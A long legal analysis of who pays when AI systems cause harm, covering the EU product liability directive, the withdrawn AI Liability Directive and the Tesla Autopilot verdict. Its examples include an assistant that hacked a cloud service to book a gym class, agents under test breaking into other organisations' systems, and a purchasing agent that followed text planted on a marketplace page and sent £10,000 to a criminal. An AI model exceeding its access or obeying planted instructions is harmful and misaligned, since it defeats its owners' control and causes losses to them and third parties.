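The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires EU countries, from 9 December 2026, to let people claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI system without showing that the maker was careless. It replaces a product liability law from 1985. The developer can owe the whole loss under this directive, whereas it pays nothing under the scam rules in Britain, Singapore, Australia and the EU. It can be liable because the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

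Information does not count as a product, so no one can use the directive to sue over bad advice in an e-book. A company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. That argument is weaker for an agent, which does harm by acting. According to the preamble, the directive covers software partly because software can cause damage "through its execution".

The directive covers only three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for work. Only people, not companies, can claim. Victims can also recover the financial losses that follow from the damage, such as lost wages. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the €500 deductible for property damage disappears. Leaks of private data fall outside the directive.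 In IMDA's example of the assistant that hacked a cloud service to book a gym class, the people whose documents leaked would have no claim under it. If the assistant had deleted their family photos, they would have a claim, unless they could restore the photos from a free backup.

### Which countries and which products

Each EU country has to pass its own law to carry out the directive. With less than four months to the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules will cover apps and AI systems there from 9 December,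 according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reports.

In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a company under the directive itself. She must sue under the old national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, but the rest of the UK need not.

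The directive's original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law covered products from before that date. Neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the date to 8 December.

A model that is already on sale stays under the old law, even if it injures somebody in 2028. But if its developer releases an update that counts as a substantial modification, the directive treats the updated model as a new product and applies to it from then on. Developers update their models frequently, so litigants could often dispute the date of the relevant version.

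### Who can owe damages

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It developed the defective product, had somebody else make it, or put its own name on it |
| Maker of a component | Its component was defective and made the whole product defective |
| Whoever substantially modifies a product | It acted outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied the product or put it into service |
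| Importer, and the manufacturer's authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Firm that stores and ships the product | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or representative inside it |
| Distributor | No liable company in the EU is identifiable, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
| Online marketplace | The same, and only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller |

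The fourth row matters because many model developers are American. A developer that sells access directly over the internet may have no importer. But the EU's AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and a victim could probably claim from that representative. The rule for marketplaces covers products that traders sell through them, and doesn't require marketplaces to take down fraudulent pages.

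A deployer that only uses a product is not in the table. It may still owe damages under a contract or under national negligence law, which the directive does not change.

### When a model is a component

A component is anything that is part of a product or connected to it, including a digital service without which the product would lose one of its functions. A language model is therefore a component whether the agent's builder runs it on its own computers or calls it over the internet. If the model is defective and makes the agent dangerous, the victim can claim from either the builder, which is liable for the whole agent, including the parts it bought, or the developer, which is liable for the model.

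The developer has a defence if the agent's design, or the builder's instructions to the developer, caused the problem. Suppose a model misreads one sensor reading in a thousand, and a builder connects it to a gas valve with no independent cut-off. The agent clearly isn't as safe as people could expect, even though the model may be as safe as they could expect of a general-purpose model.

The builder is also liable for tools that it supplies, approves or presents as part of the agent. It is not liable for another company's tool merely because the agent can connect to it, or because the builder recommended the brand or did not forbid its use. If such a tool is defective and causes harm, the victim can claim compensation from the tool's maker.

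The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes such a model and a company builds an agent on it, only the company is liable for the model's defects. The exception doesn't protect a firm that supplies software for a price, or in return for personal data that the firm uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The preamble describes open-source software as software that anyone may run, copy, change and share, so a model whose licence restricts who may use it might not qualify.

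### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

A deployer can become a manufacturer without modifying the product. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that develops a product for its own use. A shop that assembles a purchasing agent from a rented model, its own instructions and a payment tool has arguably developed a product, while a shop that subscribes to a finished agent and fills in the settings has not. The directive doesn't define the line between configuring and developing, so courts will have to draw it.

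Apart from that, a deployer becomes a manufacturer only if it makes a substantial modification. The directive uses the definition of that term in product safety rules where one exists, and the AI Act's definition may apply to high-risk systems. Where there is no definition, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

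The directive doesn't mention fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Applying the definition to some likely cases gives different answers:

| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| A shop fine-tunes an agent on its catalogue to match the shop's writing style | Probably not, because the risk stays the same |
| A shop adds a payment limit or an approval step | No, because the risk falls |
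| A clinic fine-tunes a customer-service agent to recommend drug doses | Yes, unless the developer's risk assessment foresaw it |
| A landlord gives an agent that drafts emails control of a building's heating | Yes, on the same condition |

The second row matters for safety because a deployer does not take on a manufacturer's liability by adding safeguards. The preamble sets a looser test than the definition, treating a change to the product's intended functions, its compliance with safety rules or its risk profile as enough on its own. Where the preamble and the articles conflict, courts normally follow the articles.

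The deployer must also have acted outside the original manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer controls any modification that it "authorises or consents to". If the clinic uses the developer's fine-tuning service with the developer's permission, the developer may stay liable for the result. If the developer's terms forbid medical uses, the clinic more clearly acted outside the developer's control. This gives developers a reason to grant narrow permissions and write narrow risk assessments, because the changes they neither approve nor foresee are the ones that make the deployer liable. That could be useful where narrow terms keep a model out of clinics, but less so where the developer ignores uses it could easily predict.

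The clinic has a defence if it can prove that the damage came from a part of the agent that its changes did not affect. Its main risk is failing to prove this, because the parts of a neural network are much harder to separate than a car's brakes and radio. Fine-tuning on drug doses could alter how the model behaves on unrelated tasks.

### What the victim has to prove

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, as well as how it works with connected products, its security weaknesses and any ability to keep learning. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer that published test results showing that planted text could steer its model would help its customers,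 but couldn't use the disclosure as a defence against an injured person's claim. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for harm that behaviour causes.

This is strict liability, so a court doesn't ask how much the company spent on testing. But it must still decide how safe the product should have been, and there is no settled answer for a general-purpose model.

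An injured person normally couldn't prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive shifts some of the work to the company. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile or sort its records into a form she can follow, but the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from her.

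A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a rule that it must keep logs
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use

If the victim has established the defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Another presumption helps most in AI cases. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

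National laws may differ on how easily a victim gets this help. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower bar than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than it is. Wagner's statement on the German bill raises a separate problem, which is that one article treats breaking a safety rule as a defect in itself, while another treats it only as grounds for presuming one. A developer that kept no logs would prefer the second reading, because it could then try to show that its model was safe anyway.

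In the numerical model, a developer that courts rarely caught spent far too little on safety. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions should help courts find more defects, but how many more depends largely on how readily judges order developers to hand over test results.

### Defences, and control after the sale

A manufacturer isn't liable if it never put the product on the market, if the law required the feature that made the product defective, or if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The last defence can apply to a car that a garage later repairs badly, but it rarely applies to a hosted model, because a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. While it has control, it stays liable for defects caused by its software, its updates or the lack of an update needed for safety.

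The position of a developer that releases a model for download is less clear. It may still have control in the directive's sense because it can publish a better version, but it can't install that version on anyone else's computer. The preamble frees a manufacturer from liability for missing security updates when installing them is beyond its control, for instance because the owner ignored an update. If the injured person ignored the update, a court can also reduce her compensation.

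Under the development risk defence, manufacturers also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That knowledge includes discoveries made while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. If researchers published a new way to hijack agents in March, a developer whose hosted model was still vulnerable in June would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness. This gives developers of hosted models a reason to follow security research after launch. Countries may drop the defence in some circumstances. Finland will continue to exclude it, Reed Smith reports, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

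If a hacker exploits a security weakness that makes a product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation.

### One injury and two manufacturers

Suppose a heating company rents a language model, builds an agent on it and sells the agent under its own name to control boilers in people's homes. A sensor sends a garbled reading, and the model acts on it and raises the water temperature. The water scalds a tenant, costing her €20,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and a pipe bursts, ruining €10,000 worth of her furniture. The heating company had set no fixed maximum temperature. The developer had found in its own tests that the model often acted on garbled readings, but had told nobody.

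The heating company is liable as the manufacturer of the agent. The developer is also liable if the court finds that the model was defective, which is plausible because connecting models to household devices is a foreseeable use. The developer would point to the missing temperature limit as a design fault in the agent, but that defence should fail if the model's weakness was also a cause. If both companies are liable, the tenant can collect the full €30,000 from either. Neither can use its terms to limit what it owes her.

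The company that pays her can then claim a share back from the other. The directive confirms that right but leaves the shares to national law. Under Germany's 1989 product liability act, they depend mainly on how far each company caused the damage. Under Austria's rule, in JUSLINE's *§ 12 PHG Rückgriff*, they depend on the circumstances, especially each company's fault or its part in causing the defect. A company that pays without having caused the defect can recover everything from the manufacturer of the defective product or part.

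A court looking mainly at causes might assign 70% of the loss to the heating company, because a temperature limit would have prevented the accident whatever the model did. Another court might give more weight to the developer's silence and divide the loss equally. These figures are invented, and the two national rules could also lead to the same result.

| Situation | Heating company bears | Developer bears |
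|---|---|---|
| Court looks mainly at causes | €21,000 | €9,000 |
| Court gives more weight to the developer's silence | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Heating company is bankrupt | €0 | €30,000 |
| Small developer with a waiver, tenant collects from the heating company | €30,000 | €0 |
| Small developer with a waiver, tenant collects from the developer, 70:30 split | €21,000 | €9,000 |

The last two rows come from an exception for small software suppliers. A company that builds software into its product can agree by contract not to claim anything back from the software's maker, if the maker was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. In EU law that means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The waiver blocks the heating company's claim against the developer but not the tenant's. If she collects from the developer, the developer can recover only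 the heating company's share. To avoid a loss in either case, a small supplier would also need an indemnity, a promise from the heating company to cover the rest.

Most leading model developers are far too big for the exception. It isn't clear whether they could get the same protection through their standard terms. The directive bans excluding liability only towards the injured person and otherwise leaves recourse to national law, which suggests that they could. But expressly permitting small suppliers to do this would be pointless if every supplier already could. If large developers can do it, the heating company ends up in A&O Shearman's "squeezed middle".

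### What this does to spending on safety

Where both companies count as manufacturers, the directive could improve on both the 50:50 split and negligence. Suppose that the two companies in the numerical model must compensate victims in full. They split the loss equally if both spent the ideal 9 on care, but if only one spent less, it bears the whole loss. When both spend 9, each pays 10 in damages and has a total cost of 19. A company that spends less while the other spends 9 has a total cost of at least 29, so both spend 9.

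The total is then the ideal 38, as under a negligence rule that works perfectly, but the companies bear the remaining harm instead of the victims. This result depends on courts measuring each company's care accurately when they divide the loss. If they always divided it equally, the total would be 40.4, as under the 50:50 rule. The result also assumes that every loss counts as caused by a defect. The parties may need two rounds of litigation, one for the victim's claim and another for recourse.

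The deployer's incentives are worse when it only uses the product. Suppose a hotel buys a finished agent to run its boilers and leaves the temperature limit switched off, and a guest is scalded. The guest can claim from the agent's manufacturer if leaving the limit off was a foreseeable mistake that a safe product would have guarded against. The hotel's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her. Under the directive alone, the hotel pays nothing. If no other rule applied, it would have no financial reason to switch the limit on, just as the deployer in the numerical model had none when only the developer paid.

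National negligence law fills much of this gap. The guest could also sue the hotel, and a missing temperature limit is easy to prove. National law also determines whether the manufacturer could then recover part of its payment from the hotel, since the directive's right of recourse covers only companies liable under the directive. A contract could also help, for example one requiring the hotel to keep the limit on.

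Two hotels may face different rules even if both could have prevented the same accident. A hotel that builds its own agent owes damages for any defect, even without fault, while one that buys a finished agent owes them only if it was careless. That gives deployers a reason to buy agents instead of building them, which is good for guests if specialist builders make safer agents. But a hotel that knows its boilers better than any outside supplier may buy an agent when it could have built a safer one.

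### The £10,000 payment

No one could use the directive to recover the £10,000 that the shop's purchasing agent sent to a criminal, even if the shop were in an EU country or Northern Ireland and a court agreed that the model's weakness to planted text was a defect.

The money is a pure economic loss, meaning one without any injury, damaged property or destroyed data, and the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss. If the shop is a company, it couldn't claim anyway. If the shop went bankrupt before delivering the kitchen equipment, the customer would be a person rather than a company, but her loss would also be purely financial, so her claim would fail however much evidence she had about the model.

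The result could be very different if the same defect caused physical damage. If planted text had led a household agent to overheat an oven and burn £10,000 of furniture, the owner could have recovered the full amount from the agent's builder or, if the model was defective, from its developer. When the £10,000 is stolen money, the shop bears the loss and the developer and the marketplace bear nothing, unless the shop can win a claim under its contract or national negligence law. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it.

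## The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission designed the AI Liability Directive for victims whom product liability law leaves out, such as people who lose money or face discrimination, and people harmed by a careless deployer. The directive, which never became law, would have let each country decide how to split liability between developer and deployer. An earlier draft from the European Parliament had included a rule for this.

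### The 2020 draft: shares by degree of control

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25 to ask the Commission for a regulation on AI liability. It attached its own complete text, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

The draft makes "operators" liable. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running an AI system and benefits from running it, so it is what other laws call a deployer. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. It is usually a developer that stays involved after the sale, such as a company that hosts a model and keeps updating it. The definition excludes a company that publishes a model for download and has no further involvement.

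Parliament compared operators to car owners and made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, even if they had taken care or the system had acted autonomously. Both kinds of operator had to carry insurance, and no contract could reduce what they owed the victim. In return, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that led to a financial loss. People injured in the same accident shared one cap, so four people who each lost €1 million would each get €500,000. Only systems on an official list counted as high-risk, and Parliament left the list blank.

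Suppose a shop runs a listed delivery robot on software that a developer updates remotely, and the robot injures a pedestrian, causing her €100,000 in losses. Liability is joint and several, so she can collect the whole sum from either company. Once she has the full amount, the company that paid can recover part of it from the other, in proportion to "the respective degrees of control the operators had over the risk". If a court thinks the shop had 60% of the control because it chose the routes and speeds, the shop bears €60,000 and the developer €40,000. If one of them can't pay its share, the other covers the shortfall.

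Control is different from fault, since a shop that picks sensible routes has as much control as one that picks dangerous routes. Both would probably bear 60%, so the rule works much like a fixed ratio that the court sets after the accident, and it affects spending in the same way.

Dividing liability by control can lead to a higher total cost than dividing it equally. In the version of the numerical model where the deployer's part of the harm starts at 400 and the developer's at 100, a court dividing losses by control might charge the deployer 80% and the developer 20%. The total cost would then be 65.1, compared with 61.6 under an equal split and a minimum of 58. The developer's small share leads it to spend only 3.5 on care, and the deployer's extra spending doesn't make up for that. The difference is modest. It could matter more that a developer can reduce its share by giving up control,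 for instance if it stops watching for reckless customers or no longer keeps the power to cut them off.

The draft also left out many developers, because a backend operator that counted as a producer would be liable under product liability law instead. In 2020 it was unclear whether software was a product. The 2024 directive settled that it is, so if the EU passed the draft today, the deployer would often be the only operator liable under it. The deployer would have to pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the developer under product liability law.

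For systems not on the list, liability depended on fault, but the law presumed the operator was at fault. To avoid paying, the operator had to prove that it chose a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed every update. Even a careful operator had to pay if an outsider had interfered with the system and could not be traced or had no money.

### The 2022 proposal: fault, with help on proof

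The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) left liability with whoever was at fault under national law, although citizens, consumer groups and academics had strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance in the public consultation. Most businesses had called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission thought that AI products able to endanger the general public were not yet widely available, and promised to reconsider strict liability five years after the directive took effect.

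The proposal focused on evidence. If a defendant's fault caused damage through a neural network, the victim may have to show how a particular mistake in training led to a particular output, which is often impossible.

Suppose an employer uses software that rejects job applicants without human review, and a woman suspects that it rejected her because of her sex. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk. Her claim would go through these steps:

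1. She asks the developer and the employer for their records. If they refuse, she can ask a court to order disclosure, on much the same terms as under the product directive.
2. She proves a fault, for example that the developer's training data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria. If a defendant has disobeyed the disclosure order, the court presumes the breach that the missing evidence would have shown.
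3. The court checks that the developer broke a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. Failing to register the software with an authority wouldn't count.
4. The court decides whether the fault is reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
5. She proves that the output caused her loss, which here means that the rejection cost her something.

The court must then presume that the poor data caused the rejection. The developer can rebut this, perhaps by showing that the same software trained on sound data would also have rejected her. The presumption only connects the fault to the output, so she still needs the evidence for steps 2 and 5. If a recruiter had read the software's advice and then rejected her, the directive wouldn't have applied, because a human decision would have come between the output and the damage.

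The Commission treated developers, deployers and private users differently:

| Defendant | Fault the victim must prove | When the presumption is available |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a high-risk system | Breach of an AI Act duty on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction | Unless the developer shows that the victim can reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link |
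| Deployer of a high-risk system | It ignored the instructions, failed to monitor or suspend the system, or fed it irrelevant data | Unless the deployer shows the same |
| Developer or deployer of any other system | Breach of any legal duty directly intended to prevent the damage | Only if the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove |
| Private user | The same duties, depending on the system | Only if the user materially interfered with how the system ran, or had to set its operating conditions, could have done so and didn't |

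The exception in the first row rewards developers who keep good records and share them. The rule in the last row protects someone who buys a household robot and does no more than switch it on as intended.

Under the AI Liability Directive, a company that met all its duties would still have owed nothing. The main benefit for safety, as with the product directive's rules on evidence, would have been a higher chance that a careless company had to pay damages.

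The proposal had no rules for dividing the loss. The Commission expressly left "the distribution of liability over multiple tortfeasors" to national law, along with the definition of fault and the types of damage victims can claim for. If the applicant proved that the developer and the employer were both at fault, the law of the country where she sued would have determined their shares.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

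Parliament paused its work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In September 2024, a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose models and combining fault-based and strict liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025.

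The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the proposal was that national governments were unlikely to agree on it. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later spoke of "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). This explanation is plausible, because talks among governments were still preliminary more than two years after the proposal. But Poland, which chaired the talks in the first half of 2025, had wanted to continue them. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that supporters of the proposal blamed pressure from the tech industry.

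Most of Parliament's internal market committee welcomed the withdrawal. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots all opposed the proposal there. In May 2025 the committee voted 32 to 15 to reject it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. Part of the committee's argument was that the AI Act and the new product directive had barely begun to take effect, so nobody knew which gaps they would leave.

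Axel Voss, an EPP member who had drafted Parliament's 2020 resolution, disagreed with his own group and warned of a "Wild West". He and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei then asked the Commission to bring back an updated version, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect*. The German Green Lagodinsky argued in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that businesses would face more fragmented rules without the directive. But the proposal left most of the substance to national law and let countries keep rules more favourable to victims, which weakens his argument. In December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

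The same committee had commissioned a study of what should come next. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. The study found both the new product directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

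Like the single-payer rule that IMDA's group considered, this would make clear to the victim whom to sue. Its effect on safety spending would depend on whether the operator could recover the other companies' shares of the cost. If it couldn't, and no contract shifted the cost, only the operator would have a reason to take care.

### The calls to bring it back

The dispute resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents being tested at several companies broke into other organisations' systems. In a debate in Parliament on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the EPP replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

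The Commission takes a similar view. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin the week before that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In the debate, Síkela added that the AI Act and the product directive already cover some aspects of liability.

Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, makes the most direct objection, that fines punish companies without compensating victims. The Commission's answer doesn't address this. A company that loses money to a rogue agent gets nothing when a regulator fines the agent's developer. Fines can still give developers a reason to take care, so the AI Act may help prevent harm even though it doesn't compensate anyone. The 2022 text also has a problem, because its rules for high-risk systems relied on duties in the AI Act. EU lawmakers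 have since delayed a core part of that Act, and the presumption would do little where the duties don't yet apply.

### The harms left in between

The product directive doesn't cover companies, people who lose only money or private data, applicants who lose a job to a biased system, or anyone harmed by a deployer's careless use of a system that isn't defective. It also doesn't cover a break-in by a model still under test, because the developer hasn't put that model on the market. A chatbot's harmful advice is excluded too if a court treats the advice as information.

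Fault-based claims for AI damage are left to national tort law, the law on harm outside contracts (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe needs conversational liability for AI harms* therefore overstates the problem when it describes harm from chatbots as falling into a "legal vacuum". A victim can still sue, but has to prove fault and causation with whatever help her country's courts offer. For some losses, even perfect proof isn't enough. Germany's general negligence rule, for example, doesn't protect purely financial interests unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect them. The 2022 proposal wouldn't have changed that, because it made existing claims easier to prove and created no new ones.

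### The £10,000 payment

In the invented case, a shop's purchasing agent followed text planted on a marketplace page and sent £10,000 to a criminal. The agent probably wouldn't have been on the high-risk list in Parliament's 2020 draft, so its operators would have been liable only if they were at fault, but the court would have presumed that they were. They might have been liable even if they proved they had taken care, because the criminal interfered with the agent and can't be traced.

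The result depends on whose money the agent spent. The draft protected only people who weren't operators, so if the £10,000 belonged to the shop, the shop couldn't claim it from the developer. If it still belonged to the customer, who had handed it over to pay for an order on her behalf, she could claim from the shop or the developer, provided the court accepted stolen money as damage to property. Suppose the court attributed 70% of the control to the shop, because it chose the agent's job and spending power, and 30% to the developer. The missing payment limit and the developer's silence about its test results wouldn't affect those shares unless the court counted them as part of control. The marketplace would owe nothing, since it didn't operate the agent.

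Under the 2022 proposal, the shop could have sued the developer, because companies could claim too. It would have had to prove that the developer broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of loss, and to convince the court that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. The presumption of causation suits a complaint about poor training better than one about silence, because it connects the developer's fault to what the agent did. National law would have set each party's share of liability. In the table, the court puts 60% of the fault on the shop, 30% on the developer and 10% on the marketplace.

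| Rule and facts | Shop bears | Developer bears | Marketplace bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft, customer's money, control split 70:30 | £7,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| 2020 draft, the same, but the shop is bankrupt | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| 2020 draft, shop's money, or a developer that answers only under product law | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| 2022 proposal, shop proves that the developer and marketplace were at fault | £6,000 | £3,000 | £1,000 |
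| 2022 proposal, shop can't prove that anyone else was at fault | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |

The shop would have struggled to get the £3,000 from the developer. Its best evidence would have been the developer's own tests. The 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure only for high-risk systems, which a purchasing agent probably isn't. The shop would have had to rely on its own country's rules for obtaining evidence, and on a national law that lets a business recover a purely financial loss.

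## How juries divide fault: the Tesla Autopilot verdict

The EU's directives leave national law to decide how a loss is divided. In the United States, a jury usually assigns each party a percentage after hearing what each did. On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury did this for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *Benavides v. Tesla* is about a car, not an AI agent, but the roles are similar. Like a model developer, Tesla built a system that acts on its own and could limit where it ran, while the driver, like a deployer, put the system to work and was supposed to watch it.

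### The crash and the claims

The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home on a two-lane road near Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system kept the car in its lane and limited it to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave him no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

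McGee told the police that he had been looking down, and later accepted that watching the road was his job. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off when a driver ignores its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this and did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere.

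Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The victims argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

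In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because the driver was pressing the accelerator. The victims' experts conceded that he might have crashed without Autopilot. This is a serious objection to the claim about braking, but a weaker one to the claim about where Autopilot could run, since Tesla had already identified unsuitable roads in its manual.

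*Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, in The Indiana Lawyer, reports that the eight jurors deliberated for less than a day and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

### From percentages to dollars

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the dead woman's parents, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla owes 33% of each sum, or $23.1 million to Angulo and $19.5 million to the parents. Some news reports present Tesla's shares as the jury's full awards, which makes the losses look about a third of their size.

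McGee's 67% comes to $86.4 million. He was not a defendant in this trial and will not pay that share, as Reuters (2025) notes. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that the victims had sued him separately and settled. They almost certainly received far less than $86.4 million. Florida law let the jury assign fault to him anyway and charged Tesla only for its own percentage. Each percentage point of fault that Tesla's lawyers could shift to McGee therefore saved the company $1.29 million and cost the victims the same amount, less whatever the settlement covered.

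The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. That sum was not divided by fault, so Tesla owes all of it. Tesla's total is $242.6 million, usually rounded to $243 million. That is 188% of the loss, although the jury found Tesla one third to blame.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla.

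Part of the appeal is about how the fault percentage affects punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap should be based on its share of the compensatory damages, which would make it $127.7 million. Based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its compensatory share. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages.

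| If the appeals court keeps the 33% finding and | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays | As a share of the $129m loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the judgment alone | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m | 188% |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m | 132% |
| caps them at Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m | 66% |
| removes them | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m | 33% |

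In its motion, Tesla also asked the court to reduce total compensatory damages to $69 million, which would cut its share to about $23 million. The court could reject liability altogether, and then Tesla would pay nothing.

If punitive damages are capped at three times the defendant's own share of the compensatory damages, a company that is 25% at fault can owe as much as the whole loss, a quarter in compensation and three quarters in punitive damages. In a case of this size, each percentage point of fault would then add as much as $5.2 million to what the company owes.

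### When one share cannot be collected

McGee's share shows what happens when the party with most of the blame has little money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, surveys the several ways American states deal with this.

Some states, like Florida in this case, make each defendant pay only its own percentage, so victims bear any share they can't collect. Others keep joint and several liability, under which the victims could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla. Still others apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, which is 50% in Texas and 60% in Pennsylvania. In Texas, a defendant found 50% at fault for a $129 million loss owes $64.5 million, while one found 51% at fault can owe all of it.

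Other rules divide the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a 1983 California case, defendants who were 10% and 40% to blame bore 20% and 80% once the court had removed the insolvent party. Connecticut and Oregon have statutes that do the same, though Oregon exempts some defendants. A victim who was partly at fault also bears part of the missing share. In another California case, the injured driver was 20% to blame and the solvent defendant 10%, so the driver bore two thirds of the missing share.

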